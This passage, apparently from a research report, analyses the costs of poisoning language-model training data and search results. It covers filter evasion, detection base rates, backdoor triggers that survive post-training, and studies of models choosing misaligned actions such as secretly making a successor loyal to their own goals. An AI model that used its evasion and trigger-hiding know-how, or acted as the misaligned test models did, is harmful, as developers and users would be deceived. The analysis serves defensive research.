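| Trigger with a word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |

If a developer trains only on rewritten text, a seeder who needs 250 documents to survive must get about 380 past the filters if they contain preference claims, or about 21,000 if they contain gibberish. Rewriting therefore makes the gibberish backdoor about 80 times as expensive but raises the cost of promoting a kettle by only about half. A developer who also trains on the original pages loses this protection. The test measured only whether the claims survived rewriting, so it doesn't show that a rewritten claim influences a model as much as the original does.

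*It's All Training* takes rewriting much further. Its developers generated their entire corpus, mostly from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles, so an ordinary web page couldn't get in. When tested on subjects outside that selection, their largest model declined to answer on about 67% of them, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on the web. This approach would also give anyone planting text more reason to edit Wikipedia.

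The filters therefore raise costs for different seeders.

| Defense | Whose costs it raises most | Whose costs it barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Publishers of spam, keyword lists and carelessly written pages | Publishers of clear, well-organized text, true or false |
| Comparing wording | Networks that reprint articles | Publishers who reword each one |
| Comparing meaning | Publishers who reword one article many times | Publishers who put one claim in many different articles |
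| Automatic rewriting | Saboteurs who need exact strings or gibberish | Publishers of plain claims and preferences |

A fluent false claim is the weak point in all four rows. It's also what states and companies most often want to plant.

### What varied text costs

Rewording each article used to require a writer, but a model can now do it. The table gives four rough estimates of the cost, based on three sources. Where a source gives only chip-hours, I assume a chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate used for Olmo 3. The last column gives the cost of 28,000 articles, the earlier estimate of how many a seeder must publish on its own site to get 250 into a corpus.

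| Basis for the estimate | Cost per article | Cost of 28,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Small models run in bulk, from *It's All Training* | 0.008 cents | $2 |
| Cheaper commercial model, from Slocum and colleagues | 0.04 cents | $11 |
| Dearer commercial model, from Slocum and colleagues | 0.2 cents | $56 |
| Models of 7–9 billion parameters rewriting news, from the forensic study described below | 0.5 cents | $152 |

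The first row is based on 6,145 chip-hours for almost 80 billion tokens, or about 15 cents per million tokens, and assumes articles of 500 tokens. It excludes the cost of development work and of using a stronger model to prepare training examples. The last row is based on an average of 95.5 chip-hours to rewrite 5,031 articles seven times each. None of the rows uses the most capable current models, which would probably cost more, but a seeder hardly needs one to reword an article.

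Text that is cheap to produce tends to be repetitive. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared over two million human comments on YouTube videos with comments from 35 language models. Comments from a single model varied least, and making the model's word choices more random barely increased their variety. As the number of comments per video grew, machine-written sets lost variety faster than human ones. But the most varied machine-written text, drawn from many models, survived a simulated curation pipeline about as well as human text.

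Even if a seeder discarded nine of every ten drafts, writing 28,000 usable articles would cost between about $20 and $1,500. At the hypothetical ten cents per attempt used so far, the same articles cost $2,800, so most of that would have to pay for something other than writing. Checking the articles could easily use up the rest. A person who earns $15 an hour and spends one minute on each would add 25 cents per article, or $7,000 in total.

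### Mass production leaves traces

At least one real campaign seems not to have checked its text. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitate news outlets for *Propaganda Forensics* (2026). The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that the French government agency VIGINUM and security researchers at Insikt Group exposed in 2025.

The researchers used a language model to look for leaks, meaning traces of the instructions given to the model that wrote the article or of its comments on its own output. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, spread across 50 of the 84 sites. One article opened with the writing model's ten-point checklist of completed tasks, which included rewriting the original in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and speaking well of Putin.

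Nearly 10% of the articles also shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample of real French newspaper articles. The articles in the collection quoted people about a third as often as the real ones did.

These figures are approximate. Nobody checked the leak detector against human judgments, and one of its examples, an English invitation to subscribe by email, could be ordinary website text. The researchers could collect only articles that were still online while the sites were shutting down.

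Standard filters would miss most of these traces. If two articles of equal length share half their sentences and nothing else, *J* is about 0.33, and MinHash would match about one such pair in 500. A filter for repeated passages, like the one used for Olmo 3, would remove the longer shared sections and leave the rest of each article.

The leaks are more useful for judging sites than articles. If a developer removed only the flagged articles, 91% of the campaign would remain. Dropping every site with a leak would remove 60% of the sites, but also honest publishers who use AI carelessly. Leaks are probably also the easiest trace for a campaign to clean up, because the seeder can run the same detection software before publishing.

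## Why is it hard to find rare planted text among trillions of tokens?

A fluent, original page with a false claim can pass both quality and duplicate filters. A developer could also train a program to detect planted text, but planted documents are so rare that even a very accurate detector would flag mostly ordinary pages.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and a seeder planted 250 of them, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. The base rate, or the share of screened documents that are planted, is 1 in 40 million. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags about 248 planted documents and about 10 million others, so only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is planted.

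Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of planted documents that the detector catches and *f* is the share of innocent documents that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged document is planted is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate *f* has to be about equal to *bd*, the share of all documents that are both planted and caught. That is one wrong flag per 40 million innocent documents, a rate 40,000 times lower than 0.1%. Catching more of the planted documents hardly helps, because finding all 250 would add only two or three correct flags, while a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 10 million wrong ones.

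Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. In the paper's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from break-ins. Even if the software catches all 20, a third of its alarms will be false if it wrongly flags just one in 100,000 of the other records. Axelsson expected staff to ignore a system in which half the alarms were false. The base rate in that example is 800 times higher than in the corpus.

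At $15 an hour and one minute per document, reviewing the 10 million flagged documents by hand would cost $2.5 million, or about $10,000 for each planted document found. Reviewers might also miss many of the planted documents, since a false founding date looks like any other date.

### How accurate are real detectors?

It is optimistic to assume that a filter can catch 99% of planted text while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of clean text. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for planted image-and-caption pairs on clean data. The filter wrongly removed 5–10% of the pairs in datasets drawn from one source and 20% of those in a mixed dataset.

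Detectors can also miss planted text when it is fairly common. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary ones, and most of the screening methods it tested found none of the planted ones. The planted examples read like normal training data and contained nothing harmful.

A detector can look better on test sets than it would be on the web. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter first flags documents using a list of 6,178 keywords. On two test sets in which more than a third of the documents were unwanted, 44–58% of the documents the list flagged were unwanted. On ordinary web text, the list flagged 8.42% of documents. A classifier then checked those documents and confirmed only about one in nine when set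 to flag any it scored as more likely than not to be unwanted.

Detectors of machine-written text have a similar problem. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open detector to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages.

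But a detector of machine-written text would also flag many documents that nobody planted. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. A perfect detector of such text would flag about 2.4 billion of the 10 billion documents. Even if all 250 planted documents were among them, planted documents would be only about four times as common in the flagged set as in the full set.

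Requiring two different detectors to flag a document is more promising. On 1.77 million of the older pages, two detectors that work in different ways both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When mistakes are unrelated, the error rates multiply, so two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary documents would both flag only 10,000 out of 10 billion, and would still catch 245 planted ones. Adding a third such detector would reduce the false alarms to about 10 and still catch 243 planted documents. However, nobody has shown that three such detectors of planted text exist, and detectors trained on the same examples probably make many of the same mistakes.

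### Deleting 10 million innocent documents may cost little

Axelsson's staff had to investigate each alarm, but a developer can delete every flagged document without looking at it. This would remove 99% of the planted documents and leave two or three, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create the gibberish backdoor. It would also delete 10 million documents that weren't planted, which is 0.1% of the corpus.

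Developers already discard large amounts of crawled text. The Olmo 3 team left out about 249 billion documents. Penedo and colleagues used three simple rules about punctuation, repeated lines and short lines to remove about 22% of the tokens, because doing so raised the average test score by about 1%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how losing much more text affects a model. They deleted every document that the keyword list flagged, many of them harmless, and trained a model on the rest. It averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on everything. They repeated some of the remaining text to make up for what they had deleted, so the experiment doesn't show how this filtering would affect a developer who is short of data.

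Deleting wrongly flagged pages loses little information because web pages repeat each other. *CleanBase* (2026), which tests a way to remove malicious documents from the databases that chatbots search, found that wrongly deleting some documents had a negligible effect when others contained the same information. I therefore think the usual conclusion is too pessimistic. Deleting flagged pages can still be practical even when most flags are wrong and human review is impractical.

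### Where wrong deletions do harm

Deleting suspicious text does little harm only if the mistaken deletions are spread thinly over the whole corpus, but real filters make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others.

Small languages have the least text to spare. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) combined three collections of Somali text and got 1.37 million documents, including duplicates. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would remove only about 1,400. But if it did as badly on Somali as the open detector did on bilingual pages, it would remove about 390,000.

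Similar problems arise with dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the word list used to filter the C4 corpus removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

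*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined which groups are named in sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier used for another corpus flagged only 8.1%. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

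These filters target offensive or low-quality text, but a detector of planted text could be just as uneven. One trained on Pravda articles might also flag text by an independent writer who opposes NATO.

Screening can fail on a niche subject if the detector wrongly flags most of the honest pages about it. Suppose 40 honest pages give the Brindle's founding date as 2019 and 250 planted pages give it as 1911. A detector that removes 99% of the planted pages and none of the honest ones leaves two or three pages giving 1911 against 40 giving 2019. But if the honest pages all come from hobby sites that share a template, and something in the template sets off the detector, it might also remove 38 of them, leaving the false date about as common as the true one. Visokay and colleagues found that wrong flags cluster on particular sites, apparently because of their templates, so this could well happen.

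For such subjects, a developer could hold flagged pages back until it trains its next model and see whether more evidence turns up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time policies" for security alarms, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Human review is also affordable where there is little text. Checking 1,400 Somali documents at 25 cents each would cost about $350, if the developer could find people who read Somali.

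### Screening sites, claims and topics

A developer can raise the base rate by screening domains instead of individual documents. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. Suppose the 10 billion documents come from the same number of domains, and the seeder has spread its 250 documents over 100 of them. Then one domain in 336,000 contains the seeder's text, compared with one document in 40 million.

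Detector accuracy is the same throughout the table. The numbers of clusters and of documents on a topic are hypothetical. Reviewers earn $15 an hour and spend one minute on a document or five minutes on a domain or cluster.

| What the developer screens | Number screened | Planted | Base rate | Wrong flags | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 10 billion | 250 | 1 in 40 million | 10 million | $2.5 million |
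| Domains | 33.6 million | 100 | 1 in 336,000 | 33,600 | $42,000 |
| Clusters of documents making the same claim | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | $1,250 |
| Documents on one sensitive topic | 1 million | 250 | 1 in 4,000 | 1,000 | $312 |

Checking a whole domain rather than a single page also gives a detector more evidence. *DeGenTWeb* (He et al., 2026) describes a detector of sites whose text is mostly machine-written. With one page per site, it wrongly flagged 0.70% of human-written sites and missed 15.2% of machine-written ones. With 15 pages, those rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. One site it still wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which language models have memorized so well that its text looks machine-written.

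Those error rates are low enough for their purpose because He and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of recently archived sites are mostly machine-written, so over 99% of the flags would be right. If an equally accurate detector were used to find 100 planted sites among 33.6 million, only about one flag in 400 would be right. It would also have too few pages to judge most sites, since only 9% of the 1.3 million sites that He and colleagues sampled had 15 suitable pages.

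Screening domains doesn't help much if the seeder puts all the planted text on one site, because the screen then has to find 1 domain in 33.6 million. It also fails when the text is planted in comments on other people's sites, where most of the text is honest.

Clustering similar pages exposes a repeated claim wherever it appears. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tests a related idea by looking for influential words that recur across the pages a chatbot retrieves. The method can't distinguish pages that agree because somebody planted them from pages that agree because the claim is true. A real product recall, for example, would also produce a sudden cluster of similar pages.

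Screening by topic gives the best base rate in the table, but the developer has to guess the topic, which is easier for an upcoming election than for a kettle company's founding date. The advantage also shrinks as the list of topics grows, since 1,000 topics of that size would produce a million wrong flags. Screening by topic may also miss backdoor triggers, which a saboteur can put in text on any subject.

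### What it costs a seeder to stay hidden

A seeder can respond by planting less. If the maker of the Brindle plants 25 pages instead of 250, the planting is much harder to notice, but the false date's share of the pages that give either 1911 or 2019 falls from 86% to 38%. In the retrieval study, small attacks were also harder for the method to detect, but they succeeded less often.

Spreading the 250 pages across separate domains would cost about $5,250, since holding one domain for two years costs about $21. Those sites would have little content and few links, so Common Crawl might also save fewer of the pages. To avoid forming a cluster, the company could give ten different false dates, but then each date would appear on only 25 pages.

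The seeder could instead publish more documents to make up for those the detector removes. By the *n*/*p* rule that Graf and colleagues use, if a detector removes 99% of planted documents, the seeder needs 100 times as many, so 25,000 would have to pass the other filters for 250 to remain. That would raise the base rate of planted documents from 1 in 40 million to 1 in 400,000, making the campaign easier to find.

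Backdoors are the exception because a rare trigger has no competing text and the documents containing it don't need to share a subject. A saboteur can therefore scatter 250 documents without weakening their effect. The saboteur still has to pay for enough attempts, but loses less by hiding than a company or government that wants to change a model's answer.

### What screening costs

Developers rent chips by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a common chip for this work, at $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The estimates below use $2, as before.

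Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100-hours to run their small quality classifier over 15 trillion tokens. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label 24 trillion tokens by subject, page type and quality, which took about 90,000 chip-hours on comparable AMD hardware. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that labels 18 properties of a document, including commercial bias and the countries it concerns, and processes 50,100 tokens a second on one H100.

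O'Brien and colleagues estimate that processing *D* tokens with a model of *P* parameters takes about 2*PD* arithmetic operations. Their chips each averaged 558 trillion operations a second in training. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 70,000 chip-hours to process a trillion tokens.

| Model | Chip-hours per trillion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, 0.1 billion parameters | 400 | $800 |
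| *Essential-Web v1.0* labeler, 0.5 billion | 3,750 | $7,500 |
| *propella-1*, 4 billion | 5,500 or more | $11,000 or more |
| Large model, 70 billion (estimate) | 70,000 | $140,000 |

The *propella-1* figure is a minimum because the model may also have to process about 800 tokens of instructions with each document. The estimate for the large model covers only reading, so having it write explanations would cost extra.

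Commercial models cost more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $28 for labeling 25,974 short comments with GPT-5.2, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, labeling a trillion tokens, or about a billion web pages of 1,000 tokens each, would cost at least $1.1 million.

Whether it is practical to screen the training text with a language model depends on the size of the model being trained. Training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*PD* operations, so screening the same text with a model one tenth the size adds about 3% to the computation, while screening with a model of equal size adds a third.

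A cascade saves computation by running a simple test on every document and a more demanding one only on the documents the first test flags. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, the keyword list cleared 91.58% of documents, and only the rest went to a classifier. Building and running the filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model, and about 70% of that was one-time preparation. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 used for training. The H100s may have been idle for much of that time while ordinary processors searched for keywords.

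Suppose a cascade searches for planted text in the 10 billion documents, which contain 10 trillion tokens. A small classifier processes all of them for $8,000 and flags 1% of the innocent documents. A 70-billion-parameter model then checks the flagged documents for $14,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. If each stage catches 99% of the planted documents it receives, the final set contains 245 planted documents and 100,000 innocent ones. The developer could delete them all or pay people about $25,000 to review them.

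Running the large model on everything would cost $1.4 million, so the cascade saves over 98% of the computing cost. But the large model checks only the documents the small classifier flags, so if the classifier catches only half of the planted documents, 125 get through however good the large model is. Developers often train small classifiers to imitate a large model's labels, so the two stages may also make the same mistakes. The large model would then remove fewer false positives than this example assumes.

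## Can post-training cheaply override what was planted in pretraining?

Some planted text will get past every filter, and the model will learn from it. The developer can still change the model's behavior in post-training. If post-training reliably removed the effects of planted text, developers could tolerate a fair amount of it in the pretraining corpus.

### Training on stories of good and bad AI

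The most detailed evidence concerns the persona and comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For two of the models, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. A third model got no added documents, and for a fourth the researchers removed most text about AI.

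They then gave each model 2,671 questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second action counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. Before post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without added documents, 51% with negative ones and 9% with positive ones.

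The added documents described the same scenarios as the questions, so the researchers also used a textbook to write 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. On these, the positive documents cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the negative documents made no difference.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the results on the 2,671 questions, for which the finished models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also includes models that got at most a tenth as many added documents, all added late in training.

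| Documents about AI | Misaligned choices, base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Negative, throughout training | 51% | 21% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Negative, final 1 billion tokens only | 74% | 43% |
| Positive, throughout training | 9% | 9% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Positive, final 1 billion tokens only | 1% | 9% |

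Post-training more than reversed the effect of 5.5 billion tokens of negative documents spread throughout training, leaving that model better behaved than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behavior may make the behavior easier for post-training to target. But when about 500 million tokens of negative documents were added only at the end, the finished model stayed 8 or 9 points worse than the baseline.

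This mostly works against seeders, who can't choose when a model trains on their pages. Their best chance of getting a page in late in training is to make it good enough for the developer to reuse in midtraining. Even then, supplying 500 million tokens would take about a million documents of 500 tokens each.

Ordinary post-training may also be able to bring the rate below the 34% baseline. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to Olmo 2, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, and it made the misaligned choice 8% of the time. Olmo 2 differs from their models in many other ways, so post-training may not fully explain the lower rate.

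### Why OpenAI found a smaller effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of some of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and related subjects.

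On the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the copies still ranked as expected, with the one trained on positive documents behaving best and the one trained on negative documents worst. The differences were smaller, though, and all three copies behaved much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The copies trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to produce deceptive answers. The positive copy did better on a blackmail scenario, and the negative copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

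| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens in the main models | 340 million tokens |
| Timing | Throughout training in the main models | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preferences, including safety examples | Example solutions and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Questions with two answers | The same questions, plus chats and agent tasks |

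The amount and timing of the text probably don't explain the disagreement. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens at the very end, which is close to what OpenAI did, the effect remained large after post-training.

Differences in the tests explain more of the gap between the two teams' results. Both teams found an effect on the two-answer questions, but only OpenAI ran the realistic tests, which the smaller models were not capable enough to attempt. A million documents about AI systems resisting shutdown may teach a model how to answer questions about shutdown without changing how it writes code.

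The kind of post-training probably matters too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on example answers. They first trained a model on documents about a fictional charter of fair rules for assigning ships to trade routes, then taught it to assign ships. The documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points when the model learned from example answers, but by only 8 when it learned through reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned in writing before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest ship anyway.

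### Planted brand preferences mostly fade

A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product has a similar problem. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text that included short planted questions and answers favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then trained the models on clean chat and safety conversations. The table shows how much more often each model preferred the promoted company than a clean model did, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were planted.

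| Parameters | Shift in the base model | Shift after post-training | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The larger models kept much less of the shift after post-training, but even the largest is far smaller than commercial models. If the trend continues, a planted preference would nearly vanish in a commercial model, though testing five model sizes with one short course of post-training is not enough to establish that.

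Planting more text hardly helped. In the largest model, raising the planted share from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the final shift from 2.3 points to 2.6. If the maker of the Brindle kettle paid for a hundred times as many pages, it might gain three more recommendations per thousand comparisons. The difference could be noise, since each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons.

These results may even overstate what a seeder could achieve. The planted text for each pair of companies consisted of only 40 short questions and answers, so each one must have appeared many times. Deduplication would remove most such copies from a real corpus. Part of the fading may also come from a change of format. In the largest model, planted text laid out as a labeled conversation kept some effect, but the same content kept none without the labels, which a typical web page doesn't have.

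### Hidden triggers last longer

Backdoors are harder to remove with post-training. The first study to follow planted text from pretraining through post-training was *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). It tested four planted behaviors in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a general preference for certain products and for false factual comparisons, needed no trigger.

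Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The exception was the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it still survived when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. Without the trigger, a poisoned model produced no more gibberish than a clean one.

The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted also survived clean post-training. It survived more strongly in larger models, the opposite of the pattern for brand preferences.

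Some backdoors don't last through post-training. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated theirs with a small simulation of it. Results on planted preferences also conflict. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived in models several times larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained. The two teams used different post-training data, and neither tested the other's.

### Post-training corrects what it brings out

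The difference probably arises because post-training adjusts the model's answers to particular prompts. Training works directly against a bad habit that shows up in those answers, but a habit that none of the prompts brings out changes only as a side effect of other training.

Many people ask chatbots to compare products, so a set of two million conversations probably includes thousands of balanced comparisons, even if none mentions the Brindle. But a secret trigger won't appear in any of those conversations, and developers are unlikely to find one by guessing. A trigger of eight random lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so a million test prompts with one guess each would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including it.

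Baines and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this explanation. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the shipping charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor the lowest price over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

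The model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation after this change, so a developer who checked only by chatting with it would not have noticed. Presumably a model can also describe its planted habit as wrong and still act on it.

Tice and colleagues' models fit the same explanation. The safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned user misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than power-seeking or deception by the AI. Post-training lowered the baseline model's rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 34%. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with positive documents got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%.

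In the 2024 study, the only behavior that did not survive post-training was compliance with harmful requests, which safety training addresses most directly. But the models may never have learned this behavior properly. They often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, which suggests that some effect of the planted text remained.

Some results don't fit so well. OpenAI's reasoning training involved no safety examples, yet the differences between its models still narrowed. Graf and colleagues' clean conversations probably contained few comparisons of Boeing with Airbus. A broad tendency may depend on the same parameters as the model's general way of answering, so any extensive training disturbs it, while a trigger is a narrow association that other training rarely affects. This would explain both cases, but nobody has tested it directly.

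If the explanation is broadly right, the Brindle's maker would do better to plant its false founding date than its product claims. Hardly any post-training conversation will ask when a small kettle company began, so nothing corrects the date. The false factual comparisons that survived post-training in the 2024 study, such as the Yangtze being longer than the Nile, also suggest this. However, those comparisons concerned well-known facts, and the planted text was a far larger share of the corpus than a kettle company could afford.

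A planted persona has less chance of lasting, because every post-training conversation shows some of the assistant's character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that even a developer's own persona text helps much less if the post-training conversations don't match it. A seeder cannot control those conversations.

### Adding positive documents

Developers can also use the seeder's method by adding documents that describe the behavior they want. Unlike a seeder, they don't have to get the text past any filter, and they can add it at whatever stage of training it works best.

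Such documents can determine model behavior that later training examples leave open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model specification, a developer's written description of how its models should behave. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their documents had discussed different specifications. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that training on documents about Claude's constitution (its written principles) improved behavior even on tests very unlike the documents, as did training on fictional stories about admirable AIs.

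Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and thousands of new stories about a virtuous one. Both worked much worse than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, though those documents had the advantage of matching the test questions. The researchers suggest that most of a story's words go to plot and scenery, and that their models may have been too small to apply the lesson of a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. The results suggest that activists who publish stories about honest machines, or a kettle company that publishes stories about pushy ones, would have more effect per word with short, explicit descriptions of what an AI did and why.

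When a developer adds its documents affects the cost, and the evidence on whether late additions work as well is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that adding positive documents only to the last billion tokens worked about as well as adding them throughout. Minder and colleagues found that starting early worked better for instilling values. They inserted short comments reflecting a chosen set of values into about 10% of the pretraining documents, and compared this with using the same comments only at the end. The late comments helped the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, but barely changed its values. On moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model with less training to 19 points in a larger one.

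Post-training can override a developer's documents as easily as a seeder's. The 164 opposing examples overrode text that Baines and colleagues wrote to imitate a developer's principles, so a few careless examples in post-training could undo a large set of positive documents.

### Can old tendencies come back?

Developers and their customers often train a finished model further, for example to make it better at coding. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that such training can undo post-training and return a model to the behavior it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They model training as data compression and derive that further training weakens the effects of post-training far more than those of pretraining, potentially by orders of magnitude. In their experiments, the effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained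 on more data.

If post-training only suppresses planted tendencies, they could resurface when a customer trains the model further on harmless data. A developer who had tested only the original model would have no warning.

Tice and colleagues found no such effect when they trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left it, in models with negative documents and in those with positive ones. The general claim could still hold for other kinds of further training, but this is the closest available test of planted text about AI.

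After further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all the models, including the one pretrained on positive documents, began giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Positive documents in pretraining therefore don't protect against someone who can later train the model on harmful examples.

### What each remedy costs

Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 chip-hours, which Tice and colleagues price at $35,000. They paid about $500 per billion tokens to have commercial models write the synthetic documents. The estimates below use those prices and assume training cost is proportional to the number of tokens.

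| Remedy | Approximate cost | Misaligned choices in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | $300 | 34% |
| The same, with positive documents in the final billion tokens | $600 | 9% |
| Retraining with positive documents throughout | $38,000 | 9% |
| Retraining without most text about AI | $35,000, plus filtering | 28% |

Ordinary post-training costs nothing extra, since the developer needs it anyway. Adding documents late in training costs about $300 more, including $250 to write them. On this test, adding them removed more misbehavior than retraining on a filtered corpus, at about a hundredth of the price. It also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45–47%, which would probably matter more to a commercial developer than the $300.

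The price for a larger model, such as the $2.75 million Olmo 3 reasoning model, depends on whether the amount of positive text has to grow with the corpus, which is unknown. If 500 million tokens were still enough, writing and training on them would cost about $700. If the amount had to grow in proportion to the corpus, it would cost just under $8,000, or about 0.3% of the price of retraining.

A developer who already knows what is wrong can correct it more precisely. Writing 164 corrective examples by hand, at five minutes each and $15 an hour, would cost about $205. If a model favors the Brindle, its developer could probably remove most of the bias by writing examples of fair kettle comparisons. But the developer would first have to discover the bias, and has little reason to test for it.

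None of the cheap remedies works reliably against a hidden trigger, because the developer doesn't know which behavior to correct. Retraining would work only if the developer first found the planted documents and removed them from the corpus. Otherwise the developer would spend another $2.75 million and probably train the same backdoor into the new model.

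## Is it cheaper to target a chatbot's search results than its training data?

Text planted in training data has to pass the developer's filters, and its effect has to last through post-training, but neither is necessary for a page that a chatbot retrieves.

In a March 2026 program for Consumer Rights Day, reporters for China's state broadcaster showed how quickly this can work. They invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with supposed quantum-entanglement sensors. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that they uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a marketing platform, and that within hours two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband when asked about smart wearable devices. According to China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026), several platforms were recommending it three days later. This was a television demonstration, and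 neither account gives the number of questions the reporters asked or how often the attempt failed. ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected.

### How the two targets compare

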